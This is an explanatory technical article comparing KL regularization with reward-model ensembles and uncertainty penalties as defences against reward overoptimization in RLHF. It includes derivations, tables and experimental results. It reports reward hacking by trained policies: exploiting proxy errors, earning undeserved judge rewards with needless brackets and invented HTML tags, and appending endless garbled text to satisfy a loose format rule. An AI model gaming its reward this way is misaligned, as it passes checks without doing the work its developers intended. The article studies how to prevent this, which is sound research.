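# Reward-model ensembles and uncertainty penalties compared with KL regularization against overoptimization

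## Reward models, drift and the two penalties

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Human raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers also call the reward model a proxy, because its score only stands in for the quality people care about. The language model being trained is the policy. The reference policy is a fixed copy of the policy from before this training, usually a model that has already learned from example answers.

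A proxy reward model makes mistakes, so training a policy to score highly will also find answers that the proxy overrates. The policy improves up to a point, after which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. This is called overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it without hiring human raters for every test by using a large reward model in their place. They used this model to label the training pairs for smaller proxies, and then to grade the policies trained against those proxies. Its score is called the gold reward. In their experiments, gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

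Developers can use two penalties to limit overoptimization. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy drifts, meaning as its answers move away from those of the reference policy. An uncertainty penalty lowers an answer's reward when several reward models disagree about it, or when a single reward model's estimate is uncertain. Experiments often combine the two, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. The open questions are whether the uncertainty penalty yields more gold reward for the same drift, and what happens with answers that every reward model scores incorrectly.

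### From comparisons to a score

A training example for a reward model consists of a prompt x and two answers, one of which a rater preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two answers' scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the leader 73%, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to maximize the average log-probability of the choices raters made. Engineers usually start from a pretrained language model and replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a head that outputs one number, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,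 a survey for statisticians. In practice, all the parameters are trained together. If only the head were trained, this would be an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two answers' internal representations.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every possible answer to a prompt changes no predicted preference, so the data don't determine where zero lies, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. This is harmless with one reward model but causes problems when the scores of several models are combined.

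### Optimizing against the score

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model. The reference policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. No parameters change, and n alone determines how strongly the system optimizes the proxy reward. Reinforcement learning does change the policy's parameters. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. These experiments usually use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which restricts the size of each update.

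Both procedures shift the distribution of answers, and the KL divergence measures the shift:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between the new policy and the reference policy is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference policy, taken over answers sampled from the new policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the new policy gives only answers that together had a tenth of the reference policy's probability, and keeps their relative probabilities unchanged, each of those answers becomes ten times as probable and the policy has drifted by log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

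RLHF then maximizes reward minus a charge for drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This problem has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving the last formula for r and substituting it into the objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

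Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the optimal policy under a KL penalty as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often and their scores differ by one point, the optimal policy favors the higher-scoring answer by 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues note that this would be undesirable even with a perfect reward model, because the result would no longer be much of a language model. They describe β as setting how much reward is needed to justify a given departure from the reference policy, but β alone does not determine how far the policy drifts. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein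 Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state that for a suitable β, the penalized objective is the Lagrangian form of maximizing reward under a hard cap on drift. The β that corresponds to a given cap depends on the rewards.

Best-of-n has no β, but it does have a formula for its drift:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy, we can rank the policy's possible answers from worst to best by proxy reward and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single draw is uniform in u, while the best of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The log-ratio of the second density to the first is log n + (n−1) log u, and log u averages −1/n under best-of-n sampling, so the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. Four samples give about 0.64 nats and 64 samples about 3.2. *Reward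 Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used up to 12,500 samples per prompt and reached only 8.4 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, though much of the literature treats it as an equality. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if the better output always wins, the drift is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases. The formula is close to exact when repeated answers are rare, which should usually be true of long free-form answers but often won't be of one-word answers. If no answer has probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ.

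### Combining several reward models

A reward-model ensemble is a set of k reward models that score the same answer. In the simplest version they train on the same data and differ only in their random seeds. Something has to turn the k scores into one. Coste and colleagues compared three rules:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{WCO}} = \min_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{UWO}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

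Worst-case optimization (WCO) uses the lowest score in the ensemble. Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) uses the mean score minus λ times the variance of the scores. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues also tested the mean and the minimum, and added the median and the mean minus one standard deviation.

An invented example shows how much the rules can differ. Five reward models score three answers to the same prompt. Four models give the first answer a 4 and the fifth gives it −1, which makes the answer suspect. All five give the second answer, which is plain but serviceable, a 2. The third answer is bad, but all five give it a 5 because they share an error.

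| Rule | Suspect answer (4, 4, 4, 4, −1) | Plain answer (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) | Bad answer (5, 5, 5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Median | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| WCO (minimum) | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| UWO, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The mean ranks the suspect answer above the plain one, 3 to 2. It gives the fifth model's low score for the suspect answer no special weight, so Coste and colleagues do not count the mean as a conservative rule. The median discards that low score. This makes it robust to one model that scores far too high, but it also misses a real fault that only one model detects. WCO, UWO and the mean minus standard deviation rank the plain answer above the suspect one. All five rules rank the bad answer above both, because every model gives it the same score and a penalty on disagreement therefore subtracts nothing.

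Whether UWO ranks the suspect answer below the plain one depends on λ. The variance of the suspect answer's scores is 4, so any λ above 0.25 is enough. UWO matches the mean minus standard deviation here only because of the particular numbers. Doubling all the scores doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a λ tuned for one set of reward models can be far too high or too low for another set with a different scale. The papers also calculate variance differently. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) divides by k−1, while Coste and colleagues divide by k. With five models, λ = 0.5 in the earlier paper corresponds to λ = 0.4 in the later one.

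All of this assumes that the five models' scores share a zero point, which Bradley-Terry fitting does not guarantee. If we add 4 to every score the fifth model gives for this prompt, the suspect answer gets 3 and the plain answer gets 6. The plain answer is still three points ahead, and the model's predicted preferences are unchanged. But the minimum across the five models is now 3 for the suspect answer and 2 for the plain one, and UWO gives 3.72 and 1.52. Both cautious rules now rank the suspect answer higher because of a constant that carries no information. The ranking by mean score does not change, since the constant raises both means by 0.8.

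Eisenstein and colleagues raise this problem for the median and the minimum. They address it during fitting by adding a small term to the objective that pulls the two scores in each training pair toward a sum of zero. To compare reward models, Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores by a constant so that the reference policy's answers averaged zero. This removes an overall offset but not one that varies from prompt to prompt.

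### What each penalty charges for

In PPO the two penalties can sit side by side in the reward for one answer:

$$R_{\text{UWO}}(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose that β is 0.1 and the policy now gives some answer 100 times as often as the reference policy did. The KL penalty is then 0.1 × log 100, or 0.46 points, whether the answer is the suspect one, the bad one or a brilliant one that the reference policy seldom found. The penalty depends on how far the policy has moved, not on whether the move was an improvement. Wang and colleagues call it a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage a faulty proxy can do but does not fix the proxy. Eisenstein and colleagues add that developers want the policy to move away from the reference policy wherever they can be confident of a gain.

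The uncertainty penalty, by contrast, does not depend on how far an answer is from the reference policy. At λ = 0.5 it subtracts 2 points from the suspect answer, whether that answer is new to the policy or one the reference policy already gave. It subtracts nothing from an answer on which the reward models agree, so only the KL penalty lowers the score of the bad answer in the table. At β = 0.1 the KL penalty hardly matters, because 5 − 0.46 is still far above 2. At β = 1 the same hundredfold increase in probability would subtract 4.6 points and the bad answer would lose its advantage, but so would an excellent answer with the same score.

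Both kinds of mistake occur in practice. Eisenstein and colleagues show an off-topic answer that one reward model scored highly and others did not, and a wordy non-answer that all of their reward models scored highly.

The two penalties respond to different things, so there is no reason to expect one coefficient to replace the other. Hahami and colleagues likewise say that β in the policy objective controls distance from the reference policy, that robustness to reward uncertainty is a separate matter, and that the two settings need not match.

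### Reading a reward-KL frontier

The standard way to compare methods is to plot gold reward on the vertical axis against drift on the horizontal axis. A method's reward-KL frontier is the highest gold reward it reaches at each amount of drift. If one method's frontier lies above another's, it achieves higher gold reward for the same drift. A curve that rises and then falls shows overoptimization. Low drift is also valuable in itself because, as Beirami and colleagues point out, a policy close to its reference is more likely to keep the reference's abilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) similarly notes that a method that earns slightly more reward at a much higher KL is not necessarily better. The paper's frontier for a sentiment task came from 22 training runs with different settings for how conservative the policy should be, with reward and drift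 recorded after every 100 training steps.

Researchers can collect the points on a reward–KL curve in two ways, which can give different results. Coste and colleagues plot reward and KL throughout a training run. Eisenstein and colleagues train a separate policy for each value of β, roughly to convergence, and plot the final reward and KL of each. They object to the first method because a policy partway through training may score lower than another policy at the same KL that longer training would find. A curve from a single run can therefore lie below the true frontier.

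Comparing final scores with and without the uncertainty penalty at a fixed β is no substitute for the plot, because the same β can produce different amounts of drift. The closed-form optimum depends on the reward r and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and each ensemble rule gives the optimizer different rewards. If the reference policy gives only the suspect and plain answers from the table, with equal probability, then at β = 1 the optimal policy under the mean rule gives the suspect answer 73% of the time, a drift of 0.11 nats. Under WCO at the same β, the optimal policy gives the plain answer 95% of the time, a drift of 0.50 nats, or about four and a half times as much.

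Here the more pessimistic rule produced more drift. A penalty that mostly lowers the scores of the top-scoring answers will produce less, which can make comparisons between methods misleading. If two runs have both passed the peak in gold reward, anything that slows the policy down will leave it nearer the peak and improve its final score. A larger β, fewer steps or a lower learning rate would all do this. An uncertainty penalty could score higher for the same reason, without having singled out any bad answers. A higher score at *equal drift* would rule out that explanation.

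The same settings can also produce different amounts of drift in models of different sizes. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with a KL penalty stayed stable and drifted only slightly, and concludes that the effective KL budget varies with model size.

Best-of-n sampling avoids most of this because its drift formula depends only on n. The drift at n = 64 is about 3.2 nats whether answers are ranked by the mean, WCO or UWO. As long as ties and repeated answers are rare, two rules compared at the same n also have the same drift.

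The plot is unsuitable for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning involves far more KL than best-of-n, both on the way to the peak and beyond it, and they advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across different algorithms. Some changes to a policy add drift without affecting either reward, and a small, well-targeted change can alter its behavior substantially.

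The measure of drift can differ too. For PPO, Coste and colleagues estimate drift as the average of half the *squared* log-ratio, because the plain average is noisy and can come out negative. Their PPO plots run to 150 on this scale. If the log-ratio is taken over whole answers, 150 corresponds to a true KL of at most 17 nats, so it cannot be compared directly with the 8.4 nats of their best-of-n runs. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) sweeps β to trace frontiers for a new training method, DAR, and several older ones. For DAR, the plotted KL is measured partly against the current policy and partly against the initial one, so two points with the same plotted KL may lie at different distances from the reference policy.

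## The KL penalty on its own

An uncertainty penalty is only useful if it improves on what a KL penalty already achieves, and the usual baseline for comparison is the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion, and the policy had 1.2 billion in most runs. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers, always preferring the one it scored higher, and the researchers held back a tenth of these comparisons to test the proxies. They then optimized the policy against each proxy, separately with best-of-n sampling and with PPO. The PPO runs used no KL penalty, except in one experiment on the penalty's effect.

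### Two curves for gold reward

Gold reward followed a simple curve when the researchers plotted it against the square root of the drift. With d = √KL, the curves were:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Both curves start from zero, the reference policy's gold reward. Gao and colleagues fitted the constants α and β separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient β. The fitted α sets how steeply gold reward rises, and the fitted β sets how strongly the curve bends back down.

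The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times as many nats. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times as many nats. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold near the origin. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

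Gao and colleagues offer an explanation for each constant, α and β. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, choosing answers with high proxy reward selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. When gold reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. This kind of error slows the rise in gold reward, which affects α, but it can never make gold reward fall. Gold reward falls only if the errors get worse as the policy leaves the data the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, and the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fitted β to this second kind of error.

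In the PPO runs, α was nearly the same for every size of proxy, while β shrank as the proxy grew. A bigger proxy therefore did little for the early gains but postponed the decline. A bigger policy made little difference, with gold reward peaking at almost the same drift for 6 billion parameters as for 1.2 billion.

### What changing the penalty did

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by varying the KL coefficient, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. Drift rose throughout training when the coefficient was small and leveled off when it was large, but every run followed the same curve of gold reward against drift. A larger penalty only made the policy stop at an earlier point on that curve, so they describe its effect on gold reward as equivalent to early stopping. Training without the penalty and stopping at the same drift would have given the same gold reward.

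At the same KL divergence from the initial policy, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward but no measurable improvement in gold reward, so the gap between the two was wider. This makes sense, because penalizing each nat of divergence favors the policy that gains the most proxy reward per nat. In these runs, the extra proxy reward seems to have come from exploiting the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other PPO experiments because of this wider gap.

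The finding also removes one apparent advantage of the KL penalty, that developers don't have to decide when to stop training. They still have to choose the penalty's coefficient, and to choose it well they need to know where gold reward peaks, just as they would to decide when to stop.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. Even without a KL penalty, PPO's limit on each update indirectly slows the policy's drift from its starting point. This indirect limit appeared to produce less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty, and they say they do not know why.

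An experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives some evidence that a KL penalty does more than early stopping. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions with a learned reward model, and stopped each run early according to its win rate during training. The runs without a KL penalty still did worse at all three model sizes. Judged by GPT-4.1-Nano against reference answers, the model with 0.5 billion parameters had a win rate of 12.8% without the penalty and 16.9% with it. The win rates were 21.7% and 27.6% at 1.5 billion parameters, and 44.2% and 52.8% at 3 billion.

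This does not overturn the earlier result, because Ackermann and colleagues do not plot these runs against drift and their stopping rule may have missed the peak. Their training method also makes only one update per batch of answers, so PPO's limit on repeated updates does not apply. An explicit penalty may matter more without that limit. On a separate summarization task they did sweep the KL coefficient, and no value performed as well as a variant that periodically resets the reference policy to the current policy.

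### How much drift the data can support

If the KL penalty mainly determines where a policy stops, developers need to know how far the policy should go, which should depend on how much the reward model has learned. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and found that more data gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models hardly beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times did not. They could not find a simple formula for the effect of data quantity.

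*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the drift budget in nats.

Their argument begins with a simplified world in which every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so on average no more than 2pM of them are relevant to a new prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. Even a perfect reader of the data can do no better than choose the best of those answers. The highest of j independent normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log j) above the mean, which is where the logarithm comes from. Drift imposes a separate limit. A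 policy within K nats of a reference policy that ignores reward can gain at most σ√(2K). Putting the two limits together gives:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

They also prove that a gain of the same order is possible with a suitable set of comparisons and proxy. For large budgets, the upper limit is at most about √2 times the guaranteed gain.

The practical advice is to set K near log(pM). Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons and 1% of answers are relevant to a typical prompt. Then pM is 1,000 and the budget is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. This is roughly the drift of best-of-n sampling with n = 2,700. A much smaller budget would waste some of the data. A much larger one could add little to the achievable gain and would leave more room to exploit the proxy. Increasing the data tenfold, to a million comparisons, raises the budget to 9.2 nats but raises the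 achievable gain by only about 15%, because √(9.2/6.9) is 1.15.

The 6.9 nats is only a rough figure, because nobody knows p for a real dataset, and raising it from 1% to 10% would add 2.3 nats to the budget. The rule is a better guide to how the budget should grow with data, by 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase. The theory also applies to policies that use their drift efficiently, so a budget that suits best-of-n could stop a PPO run, which needs more KL, much too soon.

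Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy size on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M fitted slightly better than √log M when the preference labels were noisy, but for the two larger proxies √log M fitted better by a statistically significant margin. The pattern also held when they replaced best-of-n with the closed-form optimum under a KL penalty, which they approximated by reweighting sampled answers.

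These fits describe the height of the peak but don't test whether the best drift budget grows as log M, so that advice depends on the theory. The experiments also didn't train any policies by reinforcement learning.

This law also differs from the 2022 curves. Its limit on the gain goes flat once K exceeds what the data can support, whereas gold reward in the earlier experiments fell. The proof of what is achievable uses a proxy that gives each answer its expected gold reward given the data, and optimizing such a proxy cannot lower gold reward on average. Real proxies are less accurate, and how far a policy falls below the limit depends on their errors.

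### When errors are too extreme for a KL penalty

The normal distributions in that argument make extreme rewards very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what a KL penalty can do when extreme rewards are less rare. The paper models the proxy reward as true quality plus an error and looks at how quickly the probability of very large values shrinks. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, for example as 1/t³. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as the normal and exponential distributions are.

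For heavy tails, they prove that however high the target for average proxy reward, and however small the permitted drift, some policy meets both. The policy gives answers with enormous rewards slightly more often and changes almost nothing else. An invented example shows how little the policy may need to change. It could gain about 10 points or more of average reward by giving answers worth over 1,000 points 1% of the time, or answers worth over a million points 0.001% of the time.

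| Reward of the rare answers | How often the policy gives them | Drift if the tail is 1/t³ | Drift if the tail is exponential, e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| Over 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

Under the heavy tail, a policy that favors more extreme answers needs less drift for the same gain, so the KL penalty becomes almost zero for any fixed coefficient. If the extreme rewards are all error, the policy gets a huge score but is no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Under the exponential tail, the drift stays near 10 nats however extreme the answers are. More generally, they prove that with light tails a bounded drift allows only a bounded gain, which disappears as the drift goes to zero.

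The negative result shows that such policies exist, but training might never find them. In the second row of the table, the reference policy gives the rare answers with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so training on sampled answers would be very unlikely to encounter one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and drift would grow together. They also show that selecting answers whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold fails in a similar way, so the problem is not peculiar to KL. Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence, which grows with the probability ratio rather than its logarithm, would at least penalize such rare answers more heavily.

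Their positive result assumes that quality and error are light-tailed and independent of each other. If quality also has no upper limit, true quality grows without limit as the KL coefficient β shrinks toward zero. When the reward is quality plus error, the factor exp(reward/β) in the closed-form optimum splits into exp(quality/β) times exp(error/β). Because error is independent of quality, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of quality, so a weaker penalty always means better answers.

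That is the opposite of what Gao and colleagues observed, and Kwa and colleagues think the reason is that the errors were not independent of quality. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality. Quality is normally distributed with variance 1. Answers within one standard deviation of average quality have normal errors with variance 4, and the proxy scores all other answers exactly. A very high score can then come from an outstanding answer or from an ordinary one with a large error. Because the errors vary more than quality does, the ordinary answer becomes overwhelmingly more likely as the score rises. The average quality of the top-scoring answers falls back to that of the reference policy, even though neither quality nor error is heavy-tailed.

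To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They could not observe the errors directly, so they measured the distribution of the rewards. Starling's rewards looked roughly normal on 16,000 passages written by a Llama 7B chat model. The Pythia model's rewards also looked roughly normal on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, but Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

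Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a distribution, so they also ran an adversarial search for token sequences with unusually high rewards from Starling. The best one they found scored only about two points above normal and was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy, for a gain of less than 0.03 points in average reward. These results point to light tails, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences and neither reward model is large by current standards. This suggests that errors in ordinary reward models do harm because they are correlated with low quality, and that they need not be extremely large to do so.

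### Who still uses the KL term

Training recipes from 2025 and 2026 mostly keep the KL penalty when the reward comes from a learned model, but many drop it when a program can check the answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the penalty as typical of RLHF. The reward comes once, at the end of an answer, while the usual implementation applies the KL penalty to each token.

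Recipes for reasoning models usually train on problems with known answers, such as competition mathematics, where a simple rule gives the reward. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. It modifies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which judges each answer against other answers to the same prompt and normally includes a KL penalty. DAPO drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it reached 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30% for GRPO. But the paper's breakdown of the improvement lists only other changes, so it does not show how much dropping the penalty contributed.

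Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give a more direct reason for removing the KL penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only near the answers it was trained on, so there is a case for keeping the policy close to them, but a rule that checks the final answer works equally well anywhere. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference policy during training. Their corrected version of GRPO, Dr. GRPO, sets the KL coefficient to zero. Kwa and colleagues suggest bounded rewards as one remedy for heavy-tailed errors, and the rule's reward is bounded because no answer can score above 1.

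*UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the KL term. Wang and colleagues cite another project in which plain PPO with rule-based rewards improved reasoning without a KL term. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped the penalty for tasks of this type, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

Ackermann and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a rule checked the answer and its format, and in the other, a small language model with access to the correct solution graded the answer. The table gives accuracy on the test problems.

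| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy collapsed without the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues saw policies get undeserved rewards from the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. The penalty's benefit to the smaller model under the judge was within the variation between runs, so most of the evidence for the penalty here comes from the larger model's collapse without it. The researchers' alternative, which steers training away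 from solutions where small changes to the policy's parameters would sharply alter the reward, beat the KL penalty in all four settings.

The KL penalty can still be useful when answers are checkable. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that the effect of GRPO's KL coefficient on reasoning tasks is not monotonic, so the best value is not necessarily the smallest or the largest. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a use for the penalty that has little to do with faulty rewards. They trained a trillion-parameter model on problems with verifiable answers and kept the KL term in the first stage. When they removed it in a test on a 104-billion-parameter model, training collapsed. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same text, and without the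 penalty this difference grew until the reward crashed.

For the second stage, Tang and colleagues retrained the original model on short, correct solutions written by the first-stage model. This reduced the discrepancy, and they then dropped the penalty so that the model could explore more freely. Their rule-based reward also had a loophole. Its format requirement was loose, and the model learned to add endless garbled text after its answer. They fixed this by changing the rule to reward only properly terminated answers.

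## Five reward models against one, scored by a gold reward model

Developers have to train on a learned reward model when no rule can check an answer. A KL penalty leaves that model's mistakes in place. Developers use an ensemble to try to remove some of them, reasoning that an error caused by one model's random initialization should be missing from the others.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this idea in a toy setting, a 20-by-20 grid split into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. An agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. As it explored the grid, a neural network learned the reward from comparisons between pieces of its path. The researchers then froze the learned reward and computed a new policy for it from scratch. With a single network, some of the new policies did much better than the original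 agent, but almost as many did much worse, earning almost no true reward. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the agent that had gathered its data.

The failures came from the outer room, which the exploring agent rarely visited. The network had little data about the squares there, so its scores for them were largely arbitrary. It scored some of them higher than any square in the inner room, and a new policy would head for those squares. Five networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, were less likely to all overrate the same squares, so McKinney and colleagues could lower the inflated scores just by averaging, without an uncertainty penalty.

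### The experiment

Coste and colleagues were the first to study ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in language models. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of human raters, but their models and data were public. They fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter policy from the open Pythia family on 10,000 example answers. The 7-billion-parameter gold reward model came from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for RLHF research, whose developers had trained it on human preferences. The fine-tuned policy then wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model scored both.

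Coste and colleagues used those scores to make two sets of training labels. In the clean set, the answer with the higher gold reward was always preferred. In the noisy set, they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree about that often. The flips also shrink the reward scale. A reward model trained on clean labels can learn an arbitrarily large gap between two answers, but with noisy labels the better answer wins only 75% of the time. The ideal gap under the Bradley-Terry model is then log 3, or 1.1 points, however much better the answer is. This makes random differences between reward models larger relative to the real differences between answers.

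The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and most experiments used the 44-million size. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same labels with the same settings. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring head and the order of the training examples. McKinney and colleagues had given each member its own sample of the data, but Coste and colleagues did not, because reward models perform worse with less data. The five members shared their pretraining, their fine-tuning and every flipped label.

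The single-model baseline is the average of five results, each from optimizing against one member alone. Some members led to overoptimization and others did not, and their loss on held-out comparisons did not predict which would. In one set of best-of-n runs, the member with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. A developer with a single reward model could not have used this loss to tell a good seed from a bad one.

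### Best-of-n sampling

Coste and colleagues sampled answers to 1,000 prompts and ranked them with single reward models and with ensembles, using best-of-n selection with n up to 12,500. They stopped there, at a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, because generating and scoring the answers took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs. For each n, they averaged over every possible set of n answers from a larger pool, so the results don't depend on drawing one particular set. Their code, *llm optimization*, uses a pool of 12,600 answers by default. With that pool, about 99% of the possible sets at n = 12,500 include the top-ranked answer, so the end of each curve is close to the gold reward of the top-ranked answer to each prompt, averaged over the 1,000 prompts.

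At the end of the curves, all three ensemble rules had up to about 30% more gold reward than the single models with clean labels, and up to about 75% more with noisy labels. WCO and UWO showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean rule, which averages the five scores, overoptimized with noisy labels. The clean-label test was easier because Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe at these values of n without noise.

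Methods compared at the same n drift practically the same distance from the reference policy, so the ensembles' gain did not come from staying closer to it. This also makes these results the paper's best measurements of gold reward per unit of drift. The 75% figure compares scores at n = 12,500, where some of the single models had already declined from their peak, so it overstates how much higher an ensemble's peak is than a single model's.

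### PPO with and without a KL penalty

The PPO runs lasted 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO finished with more gold reward than the mean rule or a single model, but their gold reward still fell somewhat after peaking. A KL penalty with β = 0.01 stopped the fall without notably reducing gold reward.

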